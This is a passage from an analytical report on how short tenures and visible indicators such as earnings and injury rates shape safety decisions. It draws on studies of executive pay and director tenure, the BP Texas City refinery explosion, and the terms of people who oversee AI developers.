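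Only about 10% of the people approached for the survey took part, and they described what their companies might do, not what the companies had done. Pressure from the stock market can't be the whole explanation, because executives at the 46 private firms in the survey were at least as ready to cut discretionary spending as those at public firms.

### Investment when a chief executive's shares vest

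*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) examined chief executives' actions. Companies pay chief executives partly in shares and options that they can't sell or use until a set date, when they vest. A chief executive with a lot of shares vesting this quarter will probably sell some, so she has a reason to care about this quarter's share price. The vesting date usually depends on a grant made several years earlier, so it is unlikely to reflect the company's current prospects. Vesting is therefore better than share sales for testing whether concern about the short-term share price affects investment, since a chief executive might both sell shares and cut investment because she expects bad news.

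The sample covered 26,724 quarters in the careers of American chief executives from 2006 to 2010. When the value of vesting shares and options was one standard deviation higher, growth in research and capital spending was lower by 0.2% of the firm's assets a year. That is about a tenth of what the average firm invests, or $1.8 million for a median-sized firm.

Edmans and colleagues considered two other explanations. Boards might time vesting to coincide with a decline in good investment opportunities, but the result held when they counted only grants at least two years old. Chief executives might also have been cutting waste, but then other signs of efficiency should have improved too, and operating costs and sales growth didn't change. This evidence against the waste explanation is indirect, and Edmans later acknowledged in *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (2019) that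 it is hard to prove that investment cuts destroy long-term value.

The chief executives seemed to benefit. Their companies were more likely to issue optimistic earnings forecasts in quarters when the executives' shares vested, and the executives tended to sell shares just after such forecasts.

In the same results, the chief executive's age, her years in the job and whether she was new had no clear relationship with investment growth, although the vesting of her shares did. Edmans and colleagues included these three characteristics only as controls, so this wasn't a proper test. But the results suggest that a date in a chief executive's contract can shorten her horizon for a few months, however long she has been in the job or expects to stay.

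The evidence on career prospects is mixed. The link between vesting and investment was generally weaker for younger chief executives, who have more to lose if the damage shows later. But in the survey by Graham and colleagues, companies with younger chief executives were somewhat more willing to delay a valuable project than those with older ones (59% against 46%). A long career ahead might make people more careful about lasting damage or more anxious about a bad quarter.

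### Injuries at firms that just meet their forecasts

Of these studies, *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) is the most closely related to safety. It compares injury rates at firms that met or just beat analysts' earnings forecasts with rates at firms that missed their forecasts or beat them comfortably. A firm that only just meets its forecast is more likely than others to have strained to do so.

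The injury data came from records that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, compiled from 2002 to 2011. The sample had 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces, such as shops or factories, belonging to 868 firms (MetroForensics, 2017). The records cover injuries serious enough to need medical attention or time off work.

OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports that about one worker in 24 was injured each year at firms that met or just beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other firms. After Caskey and Ozel adjusted for other differences, injury rates were still 5% to 15% higher in periods when a firm met or just beat its forecast.

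The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. In their summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Caskey and Ozel suggest that firms spent less on safety training and supervision, while employees worked faster or longer hours. The data don't show safety spending separately, so the cut in safety spending is an inference.

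Injuries were not most common at firms that beat their forecasts comfortably. They should have been if surges in orders were raising both earnings and injuries without anyone neglecting safety. Managers willing to strain for an earnings target might also be willing to leave injuries off the record, which would make the true gap larger than the reported one.

The link was weaker in three settings:

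- industries with strong unions, which negotiate safety measures and make sure firms follow them
- states where injuries raise a firm's insurance costs for workers' compensation by more
- firms with many government contracts, which they can lose because of a poor safety record.

In each case, someone other than the board had given managers a reason to care about injuries in the current year. These differences are hard to explain if the extra injuries came only from having more work to do.

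This is evidence that pursuing a visible indicator can make work less safe, although the indicator was earnings and the people under pressure were managers and employees. It also concerns fairly common injuries, whereas a refinery could neglect its pipes for several years without any change in its injury rate.

### Safety targets in executives' pay

A board can try to offset the focus on earnings by tying part of the chief executive's pay to safety. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found that firms followed by more stock analysts were more likely to have safety clauses in their chief executives' contracts, invested more in safety, and had fewer injuries. Because these differences occurred together, the lower injury rate can't be attributed to the clauses.

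The published version of *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* links greater analyst coverage to fewer injuries, even though analysts publish the forecasts that firms strain to meet. A possible explanation is that analysts pay attention to more than those forecasts. Analysts based near a workplace had a stronger effect than distant ones, and managers discussed safety more often on earnings calls when more analysts were present. The effect was also stronger at firms with weak internal governance, where directors were presumably checking less themselves.

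A safety bonus may be too small to change what a chief executive does near the end of a quarter. In Edmans and colleagues' sample, an average of $785,000 in shares and options vested each quarter. Nothing vested in 62% of quarters, so the average in the rest was about $2.1 million. If missing a forecast lowered the share price by 10%, a chief executive with that much vesting would lose about $210,000. Suppose her contract also pays $100,000 a year for a low injury rate. Putting off maintenance for one quarter to meet the forecast might barely affect her chance of earning that bonus, so the bonus gives her little reason to miss the forecast instead.

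A much larger clause would run into the multitask problem. If the board pays for a low injury rate, managers have more reason to prevent falls and cuts, but also to discourage workers from reporting them. They gain nothing from replacing a corroded pipe that will probably last until they leave. The board could add the number of overdue repairs to the clause, but then managers might reclassify repairs as less urgent.

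Holding back pay for longer would help with harm that appears within a few years. For example, a board could let shares vest only three years after the chief executive leaves. This would help much less with an accident that has a 1% chance of happening each year, because about 97% of chief executives would see no accident in those three years and would collect their shares in full, whether or not they deserved them.

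### What directors gain and lose with time

Long-serving directors know the company better, but they may grow too close to its managers. In a survey that Huang and Hilary cite, 74% of investors said long tenure was a problem. Huang and Hilary tried to find the length of tenure that best balances knowledge of the company against the risk of closeness to its managers.

One study compared each board's average tenure with the firm's Tobin's Q, which is roughly what investors think a firm is worth relative to the value of its assets. Q rose with average tenure up to about ten years, then fell. The effect was small, as moving from an average of five years to seven was associated with a rise in Q from 1.697 to 1.720, a little over 1%. The quality of acquisitions, financial reporting and chief executives' pay arrangements also rose and then fell with tenure.

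A struggling firm may find it hard to recruit new directors, so poor performance could cause long tenure rather than result from it. To address this, Huang and Hilary looked at 151 sudden deaths of outside directors, from causes such as heart attacks and accidents. After adjusting for market movements, the firm's share price fell by 1.4% over three days when a death moved the board's average tenure away from the best level, and rose by 1% when a death moved it closer. This is good evidence that investors care about the experience on a board, though investors can be wrong, and share prices needn't reflect risks that fall mostly on workers or neighbours.

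Short average tenure did more harm at firms that outsiders found hard to understand, such as those where analysts' earnings forecasts were inaccurate. Long average tenure generally did more harm where the chief executive was powerful, for instance as the company's founder. Short tenure may therefore be especially harmful on the boards of companies with complicated technology, including AI developers. But some of those companies also have powerful founders, which makes long tenure risky too.

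*Should Independent Directors Have Term Limits?* (Dou, Sahgal and Zhang, 2015) was more favourable to long service. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of holding on to your board members*, the study looked at large American firms and counted directors as long-serving after 15 years. These directors attended more meetings and sat on more committees, so they did not seem to have stopped paying attention. Firms with more of them paid their chief executives less, were less likely to misreport earnings deliberately, and tied chief executives' job security more closely to performance.

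The two studies disagree about pay and financial reporting, but perhaps less than it seems. Huang and Hilary used the average tenure of the whole board, while Dou and colleagues used the share of very long-serving members. A board with two directors who have served for 20 years and seven who have served for six years averages about nine years, close to the best level in *Zombie Board*. A few veterans among newer colleagues might give a board most of the benefit of experience without much loss of independence.

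Companies also choose which directors to keep. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *On Long-Tenured Independent Directors* (2017) reports that long-serving directors are disproportionately likely to become lead independent director, the head of the outside directors. Boards may be keeping their most diligent members, in which case requiring every director to stay for 15 years wouldn't produce the same results.

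Age might also be confused with tenure. Masulis, Wang and colleagues' *Directors* found that older independent directors attended fewer meetings and were less likely to serve on important committees, while Dou and colleagues found the opposite for long-serving directors. ECGI's *Directors*, a summary of the Masulis and Wang research, reports that the drawback of age can shrink or even reverse at firms that need more advice. A limit on tenure would remove some experienced directors in their fifties but still let companies appoint new ones in their seventies.

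All of these studies have a more basic limitation for the argument about short horizons, because they measure how long directors have already served rather than how long they have left. Under a strict nine-year limit, a director in her ninth year has long experience but less than a year left. If new directors perform badly, inexperience is a simpler explanation than a short horizon, because they usually have the most time left.

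### The dispute over staggered boards

Staggered boards give directors three-year terms instead of one-year terms, but they also protect a company from takeovers, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of term length. On a nine-member board, a hostile bidder who wins every contested seat gets three at the first annual meeting and a majority only at the second. Supporters say this protection lets managers invest in projects that take years to pay off, while opponents say it protects bad managers.

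Bebchuk and Cohen argued in 2005 that companies with staggered boards were worth less. Huang and Hilary found the opposite, although they included staggering only as a control variable. They attributed the difference to their later period and to comparing each firm with itself over time. Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2017), in *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited*, also studied firms that changed their board structure. They found no sign that staggering reduced value, and it was associated with higher value at firms where innovation or relationships with employees, customers and suppliers mattered more. Amihud, Schmid and Solomon (2018), in *Settling the Staggered Board Debate*, concluded that staggering has no significant average effect on value but helps some firms and harms others.

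The effect of staggered boards is hard to isolate, partly because companies choose whether to have them. A firm about to start a ten-year research programme might stagger its board because of the programme. If its share price then rose, it would be unclear whether the board or the programme was responsible. The Argentine lotteries avoided this problem by assigning term lengths at random, but companies are unlikely to do the same for their directors.

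Even a clear benefit from staggering board terms wouldn't show that longer terms lengthen directors' horizons. The benefit could come from executives who no longer fear a takeover, while the directors, who expected to stay for a decade anyway, behave as before.

### From executives' pay to directors' choices

Executives and directors have different reasons to think about the short term. A chief executive can lose a large sum, or her job, over one quarter's earnings. An outside director may own shares too, but she usually has another career or is retired, and she doesn't decide whether to postpone a repair. Applying the effect size in *Equity Vesting and Investment* to her would be a mistake.

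The evidence on executives is still relevant to directors because it shows the danger of relying on figures that managers are trying to hit. Directors help decide which targets a chief executive's pay depends on and which safety figures reach the board. If those figures are earnings and injury rates, directors have good reason to worry about maintenance and other work that neither figure covers, however long they have served.

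None of these studies recorded which safety indicators directors asked for, so they can't show whether directors with short horizons prefer quick and visible ones. The records that Huang and Hilary collected could help answer a related question about experience. When a long-serving director dies suddenly, the board loses experience for reasons unrelated to safety. Researchers could check whether such boards later rely more on simple injury counts in the chief executive's contract. To study horizons, they would need directors who have served equally long but have different amounts of time left, for example because one is close to a mandatory retirement age.

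Directors can use the injury findings before that research is done. When a company has barely met its earnings forecast, they could ask for that quarter's overtime hours, cancelled training and postponed repairs. Managers would find these figures harder to manipulate if the board asked for them only occasionally and without warning.

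## What accident investigations found about the indicators being watched

Company data rarely show which safety figures a board or regulator asked for. Accident investigators can often find out because they read internal documents and question the people involved. Most of their findings concern whether relying on a visible indicator makes an activity less safe, but one case also provides evidence about managers with short tenures.

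That case is BP's oil refinery in Texas City, which exploded in 2005. The government's investigation, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), drew on more than 30,000 documents and 370 interviews. At the board's urging, BP also set up and paid for the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) to examine safety at all five of its American refineries. People usually call it the Baker Panel, after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker.

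On 23 March 2005, workers at Texas City were restarting a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of an old vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. The vapour caught fire, most likely from the engine of an idling pickup truck. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around nearby trailers and injured 180 others.

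### A very good injury rate

BP judged safety at its Texas City refinery mainly by the recordable injury rate, the yearly number of work injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers. Before the explosion, the refinery's rate was a third of the industry average. In July 2004, its managers told a visiting senior executive that the rate was their best ever. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

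Three workers had died at the refinery in 2004. The recordable rate leaves out deaths, so none of the three made it any worse.

In 2003 and 2004 the rate was also the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus scheme, where safety counted for 10% of the total and cutting costs for 50%. The site's bonuses went up in 2004 despite the deaths.

The strongest evidence that the indicator affected a decision comes from the executive responsible for health and safety across BP's refineries. He told investigators that BP's leaders had considered intervening further at Texas City but didn't because injury rates had improved. Further intervention might not have prevented the explosion.

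BP had reason to pay attention to injuries, since 70% of the deaths among its employees and contractors worldwide in 2003 involved driving. The Baker Panel didn't criticise the company for trying to reduce these deaths, but it did criticise BP for also treating falling injury rates as a sign of good process safety, the prevention of rare, large releases of energy or toxic material. Precautions against driving deaths, such as wearing seat belts, don't prevent releases from corroded pipes.

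### What other figures showed

BP had other figures that gave a worse impression of Texas City:

| At Texas City | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks and other unplanned releases | 399 | 493 | 607 |
| Process-safety tasks completed (target 90%) | 95% | not given | 79% |
| Overdue equipment inspections | 2,105 | 1,641 | 1,788 |

The "tasks" were jobs that arose from audits, hazard studies and accident investigations. The refinery's process-safety manager said that the completion rate had fallen since BP took it out of the bonus formula in 2003. The timing fits the multitask problem quite well, although the refinery was also short of money and staff.

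Some of the increase in leaks might reflect better counting, since BP announced in 2003 that it would start monitoring them across the company. The total number of overdue inspections fell over the two years, largely because the refinery caught up on testing relief valves, but the number of storage tanks overdue for inspection rose from 9 to 342 in 2004 alone. Someone who watched only the total could have concluded that maintenance was improving.

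The most relevant warnings before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery were events that nobody was counting. In the previous five years, the liquid in the tower involved had risen above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups. Operators didn't report this, and managers didn't review the computer records that showed it. There had also been eight earlier incidents involving the vent system. Three appeared in no BP database, and the company investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. The refinery had planned to track how often equipment went outside its safe limits, but hadn't started.

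BP's leaders knew about more than the injury rate. At a meeting in September 2004, its refining leaders saw a presentation that classed Texas City as high risk. In February 2005, the refinery's managers told senior executives about the deaths, the unfinished safety tasks and workers' fears about the equipment. BP had asked for a 25% budget cut for 2005, and the head of the refinery got less than half of it reversed.

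BP's process-safety figures didn't affect anyone's bonus or performance contract, so more information might have made little difference. As with environmental spending in Chinese cities, a result also has to matter to the people who decide a manager's future.

Directors saw even less detail. The board's committee on ethics and the environment received the refineries' safety reports only after staff in the refining division had combined them. In its 2004 report to the chief executive, the division praised "real advancements" in safety and left out the three deaths and three major accidents at Texas City. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that no director had a background in refinery operations or process safety, and it called on BP to appoint one who did.

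### The warning from Grangemouth

BP should have known that injury figures were a poor guide. In 2000, its refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland had a large fire and two other serious incidents. BP's own review blamed too little long-term investment and too much attention to short-term cost cuts, which targets in managers' performance contracts had reinforced.

In 2004, three BP engineers published the lessons of Grangemouth. They wrote that traditional measures such as days away from work don't indicate process safety well, and they urged companies to develop measures for major hazards. One of the three was the process-safety manager at the Texas City refinery, which used a traditional measure of this kind as its main safety indicator and exploded a year later.

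The main criticism in the Grangemouth review was of cost targets, which nobody mistook for a measure of safety. Grangemouth and Texas City both fit the idea that managers neglect work that their targets leave out, but only Texas City shows overseers being falsely reassured by a safety figure.

### The regulator's version of the same mistake

OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, also relied on injury rates to decide where to send inspectors, and it had had reason to doubt them for even longer than BP had.

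In 1989, an explosion at the Phillips 66 chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. OSHA noted in its report to the president that the petrochemical industry had fewer accidents than the rest of manufacturing by the usual measures, including the recordable rate. The agency promised to consider the risk of catastrophe when setting priorities. In 1992 it introduced a process-safety rule, which it planned to enforce through long, detailed inspections of the most dangerous plants.

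OSHA told each of its ten regions to nominate five plants a year for planned inspections, or fifty in all. From 1995 until the Texas City explosion, its federal offices carried out nine of these inspections, none at a refinery. States that run their own programmes carried out another 48, including six at refineries. OSHA made a narrower planned process-safety inspection of Texas City in 1998, but otherwise its inspectors went there only after an accident, a complaint or a referral. After the explosion they found 301 violations that they classed as wilful and egregious.

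In the 1990s, OSHA started to collect injury data from individual workplaces. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought this had probably led OSHA to give injury rates more weight when choosing where to inspect. The new data may have made the agency's priorities worse, because it measured the wrong risk.

A shortage of qualified staff explains the reliance on injury rates at least as well as short tenure does. A detailed inspection could take weeks or months, and an official in Houston said that his office had the only fully trained and experienced team in the country, with three or four inspectors. Injury rates required little staff time and covered every workplace that had to report them. An agency head who expected to serve for twenty years would have faced the same shortage and might well have used the same figures.

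### How much an injury rate can show

Injury rates have a statistical weakness even as a measure of everyday safety. The formula is

rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

where 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year.

Suppose a refinery has 2,000 workers and a true rate of 1 injury per 100 workers a year, so it averages 20 injuries a year. If injuries happen independently, the yearly count will vary by chance between 12 and 29 in about 95% of years. The reported rate could therefore fall from 1.45 to 0.6 even if the work is just as dangerous as before. A contractor with 200 workers and the same true rate would have no injuries in about one year out of seven.

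The table shows how much work two such refineries would need to record before they could be compared reliably. It uses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| True rates at the two refineries | Hours of work needed at each | Time needed with 2,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.5 | 9 million | 2.4 years |
| 1.0 and 0.8 | 71 million | 18 years |
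| 1.0 and 0.9 | 298 million | 75 years |

An overseer with a four-year term would probably notice if one refinery had half the injury rate of another. She would probably miss a difference of 20%, and would often see differences that were due only to chance. This is why Caskey and Ozel needed tens of thousands of workplace records to study gaps of 5% to 15%. A national regulator can pool that much data, but the directors of a single company often can't.

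Luck is a poor explanation for the low injury rate at Texas City, though. If the industry average implied 20 injuries a year at a refinery of that size, fewer than one year in a thousand would have seven or fewer injuries by chance. Workers there probably had fewer everyday injuries, or reported fewer.

Under-reporting is quite plausible. The refinery's 2005 safety plan warned that people weren't reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences. BP's internal investigation found no direct evidence that anyone had deliberately hidden incidents, but it noted that the bonus scheme might discourage reporting.

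Even a perfectly accurate injury rate would have been a bad guide to the risk of an explosion. Most recordable injuries come from things like falls and vehicle accidents, and explosions are too rare to affect the rate in a normal year.

### Counting leaks and near misses

The usual alternative is to count smaller events that could have led to a disaster, along with failures to do the work that prevents one. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (the oil industry's trade body) and the United Steelworkers union agree on a standard set of these indicators. The board wanted companies nationwide to report some of them publicly.

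Such indicators vary in how close they are to the accident:

| What the overseer counts | Example at a refinery | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Releases of dangerous material | A leaking pipe | Most leaks are minor, and workers may not report them |
| Demands on safety equipment | A relief valve opens because the pressure is too high | A damaged valve may not open when it should |
| Operation outside safe limits | A tower fills past its maximum level | The gauge may be wrong, as it was at Texas City |
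| Overdue safety work | Late inspections and unfinished repairs | Managers can extend deadlines or close tasks without fixing the problem |

Events near the top of the table are easier to connect with an explosion. Overdue work comes earlier in the chain of events, so it gives an overseer more time to act, but some equipment fails soon after passing an inspection. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, recommends using both kinds of indicator together, so that each can expose problems with the other. For example, if a refinery completes all its inspections and leaks still increase, the inspections are probably missing something.

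Leak counts also suit an overseer with a short term, because a large refinery has enough leaks to reveal a trend. If leaks happened independently, a refinery with a true average of 399 a year would very rarely have 607 in one year by chance. An overseer at Texas City could have seen the increase within two years, but she would have learned little from several decades without an explosion.

### Five refineries with the same targets

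The main weakness of accident investigations is that investigators choose cases because something went wrong. Before 2006, managers at all five of BP's American refineries had performance contracts that put a similar emphasis on injuries, but only Texas City had a disaster on this scale. The Baker Panel believed that other companies also relied too much on injury rates. If nine out of ten refineries do, then about nine out of ten refineries that explode will have relied too much on them as well, even if the indicator has no effect on safety.

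The panel's comparison of the five sites helps somewhat with this problem. Texas City recorded 607 releases in 2004, while the highest count at the other four in 2005 was 99, at Toledo, Ohio. Texas City was a very large refinery, so more leaks were to be expected there, but Toledo was small and still had more than five times as many as the next site. Leak counts were therefore unusually high at Toledo as well as Texas City, although only Texas City exploded.

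Overdue inspections were a much less reliable guide:

| Refinery | Overdue inspections reported for 2004 |
|---|---|
| Texas City, Texas | 1,788 |
| Toledo, Ohio | 996 |
| Whiting, Indiana | 945 |
| Carson, California | 431 |
| Cherry Point, Washington | 0 |

The refineries counted different things. Toledo counted each point where an inspector should measure a pipe's thickness, while Carson counted a whole system of pipes as one item. Whiting tracked both but left the individual points out of its total. Including them would have brought the total to about 61,000, far more than Texas City's.

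In the six months to mid-2006, the number of measuring points overdue for inspection at Whiting fell from about 52,000 to about 4,000. BP had decided that many of its measuring points were unnecessary or not critical to safety, and it had corrected errors in its database. These changes may have been justified, but an overseer who saw only the total would have had trouble telling whether BP had inspected more points or changed the list.

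Cherry Point's zeros are even harder to believe. BP's figures show no overdue inspections there in 2002, yet the company's own auditors found 89 relief valves, 37 tanks and 81 pressure vessels past their due dates that year. The refinery might have inspected them all by the end of the year. But the panel's consultants also found overdue equipment there in 2006, when the official count was again zero, and the panel doubted that the figures were accurate. Cherry Point had the best relations between managers and workers of the five sites, so a refinery can have a healthy safety culture and still have bad data.

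Data from five refineries and one disaster can't show how well any of these measures predicts explosions. The country's 144 refineries would be a better sample, but still a small one. Suppose each has an average disaster risk of 1% a year, so that there are about 14 disasters in a decade. If the leakiest fifth of refineries are three times as dangerous as the rest, they should have about six of the 14. If leaks were unrelated to risk, those refineries would still have six or more about 4% of the time. So ten years of national data would be barely enough to show that leak counts predict disasters, even if they predict them quite well.

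Public reporting would make this test possible. It would also give companies a reason to record fewer leaks, so researchers would need an independent check such as surprise visits or automatic sensors.

### Warnings from before the explosion

Investigators who know the outcome may see warnings in statements that would have looked ordinary at the time. For example, the refinery's safety plan of 15 March 2005 included a warning that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Anyone who extended the site's past record would have made the same forecast, because 23 workers had died there in the previous thirty years, an average of one every sixteen months. The warning sounds prophetic because the explosion came eight days later.

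A survey by the consulting firm Telos is more informative because it recorded comparisons between Texas City and other sites before the explosion. At the refinery's request, Telos surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 in late 2004, and it reported in January 2005. Its researchers said they had never seen such intense worry about catastrophe among the people closest to the equipment. Contractors who also worked elsewhere pointed to hazards they wouldn't find at other plants in the area.

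This supports the claim that Texas City was unusually dangerous while its injury rate looked excellent, but it is weaker evidence that the injury rate made it dangerous. The refinery had been through years of budget cuts, its operators had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row, and it started the tower with instruments already reported as faulty. A better indicator would have helped only if someone had responded to it by spending the money or stopping the work.

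### Nine managers since 1997

The Baker Panel counted nine plant managers at Texas City since 1997, five of them between 2001 and 2003. It found that BP tended to focus on the short term, and that high turnover of managers appeared to have weakened process safety leadership at its refineries.

Two months before the explosion, the Telos consultants wrote that managers paid closer attention to individual safety because, like budgets, it counted for or against them while they were in post. Saving money on the condition of equipment was more acceptable, they wrote, because the consequences might come later, "on someone else's watch". This is almost exactly the argument that short tenures lead people to favour quick, visible results.

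It is only an interpretation of what people said in a survey and interviews. Texas City also went through a merger and several reorganisations in the same years, any of which could have disrupted safety work. Telos did not compare Texas City with a BP refinery where managers stayed for a decade under the same bonus scheme.

Senior executives, not the plant managers, decided which safety measures went into performance contracts, and refining executives in London approved the payouts from the bonus scheme. The Baker Panel said BP paid attention to injury rates partly because OSHA required companies to record them and rival companies compared them. Short tenures at Texas City may have made managers more willing to neglect risks that injury rates didn't measure, but they don't explain why BP used injury rates as its main indicator.

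The man in charge of the refinery in 2004 paid attention to the longer term. He commissioned the Telos survey, accepted its findings and argued against the budget cut. But he also praised the injury rate and responded to that year's accidents mainly by enforcing work rules more strictly.

BP's chief executive, John Browne, is a clearer counterexample. He was in the job in October 2000, when he told staff that the company would learn from Grangemouth, and he was still there in 2006. He had more than four years between Grangemouth and the Texas City explosion to find a better indicator than injury rates, but the panel found that BP's executive management believed until the explosion that those rates were a sign of acceptable process safety.

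## Who oversees AI developers and how long they serve

BP's Texas City refinery had nine managers in less than ten years. The US government's centre for testing AI models had three heads between April and July 2026. Other overseers of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have stayed much longer, including some whose formal terms last only a year.

| Overseer | Formal term | Time served so far | Who can renew or remove them | What others probably judge them on |
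|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director of the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) | None fixed | One lasted days and the next about three months. An acting director has served since July 2026 | The administration | Model tests, and support for the administration's AI policy |
| Chair of the White House Super Intelligence Force | None fixed | Since October 2026 | The president | A report due within 120 days, and America's lead in AI |
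| Heads of the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office | None fixed by statute | At most about three years, as both bodies are new | The British government and the European Commission | Model tests in Britain, enforcement of the AI Act in the EU |
| Members of the EU's scientific panel on AI | Two years, renewable | Still in the first term | The European Commission | Advice, and warnings about dangerous models |
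| Trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | One year, as described in 2023 | From a few months to about three years | The other trustees | Their choice of company directors |
| Directors of Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta | One year | More than fifteen years in some cases | Shareholders, with founders holding most of the votes | Mostly the company's results |

The last column is partly inference, because most of these bodies don't publish criteria for judging the people who run them. No study has yet linked how long AI overseers serve to the indicators they choose. Their terms and tenures can show how much pressure they face to produce quick results, but not how they respond to it.

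### Three heads in four months

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the US Commerce Department. Its scientists check new models for dangers, such as helping people make biological weapons, and sometimes test a model before its release. Developers submit their models voluntarily, as Stanciuc noted in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026).

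The government hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Financial Express (2026) reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, then became acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). He still held both jobs in November.

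Three months is too short for almost any slow work. In the delay model described earlier, where slow work is worth three times as much as visible work, an overseer who expects to stay three months does slow work only if its results take less than about seven months to appear on average. But when he started, Fall may have expected to stay for years, so his horizon could have been much longer than his tenure.

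By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. Turnover, a shortage of money and political pressure are possible causes. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while supporters think the change could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

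The lack of published reports also affects what a director gains from good work. If nobody outside the government can read the centre's findings, her reputation depends mostly on the people who appointed her and what they value, even if she serves a longer term.

### A task force with a 120-day deadline

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which answers to Trump and his chief of staff. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the government. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

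The report is supposed to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The force will also consider whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches.

Clayton could chair the force for years after the deadline, but the first thing anyone can judge him on is a report, which he can deliver on time without knowing whether its recommendations would prevent an accident. Starting with a report isn't necessarily bad, since a government needs a plan before it can carry one out. But it would be a problem if the White House treated the report as evidence that AI had become safer.

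Trump told the force to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. New models and data centres are fairly easy to point to as signs of a lead, but accidents that were avoided can't be observed. Clayton argues that the two goals go together, because falling behind would increase the risks, particularly from adversaries. If he is right, America's lead is a better proxy for safety than it looks. However, a country could also gain a lead by testing its models less.

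Clayton's other jobs may limit his oversight more than the length of his appointment does. He became intelligence director only in August, according to The National, and in November he also became acting national cyber director, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. An overseer with three jobs could have little time to look beyond summary figures, even over a long tenure.

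Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, criticised the force for lacking a durable strategy with congressional backing. Because no law backs the force, this president or the next could dissolve it at any time. Turnover in White House AI posts has also been quick. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who led AI policy there at the start of Trump's second term, both stepped down earlier in 2026, although Sacks still advises the president on technology.

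### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and the EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. No statute guarantees either head a fixed term, so both depend on their superiors, much as an American agency head does. The British institute's larger budget may help it keep experienced staff when its leaders change.

Members of the EU's scientific panel are outside experts with renewable two-year terms. Many have careers in research, so they may care more about what other researchers think of them than about reappointment. The panel can formally alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a serious risk. A false alarm would be embarrassing, but a risk the panel failed to report might never come to light. Leaver thought the same imbalance made American utility commissioners too lenient, and it exists whether or not a member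 wants a second term.

### Anthropic's one-year trustees

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share with no economic value. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of directors.

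The trust is supposed to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The short terms are meant to ensure that trustees' peers re-evaluate them often, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new appointments. The one-year term comes from these early descriptions and may have changed since. The trust agreement was not public in early October 2026, as loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

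Several trustees have stayed for more than one term. Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson joined when the trust began in 2023 and left in early 2026. Neil Buddy Shah, the current chair, also joined in 2023, and Richard Fontaine has been a trustee since 2025. Others are much newer. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July and Stubbs in October. One seat was still empty after Stubbs joined.

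A one-year term may leave more room for slow work than the delay model implies. In the model, slow work done on the first day has only a 12% chance of showing results within the year, and evaluators see nothing until the results appear. But trustees can watch each other work, so they could re-elect a colleague for a good project that she hasn't finished.

Losing the seat would also do most trustees little harm. Shah runs a global health organisation, Fontaine runs a think tank and Stubbs is a Harvard professor. The prospectus describes the trustees as financially disinterested. Their one-year terms probably put less pressure on them than they would on a full-time official in mid-career. But a trustee with little to lose may also have little reason to work hard, apart from concern for the outcome and for her colleagues' opinion of her.

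### Who can override the trust

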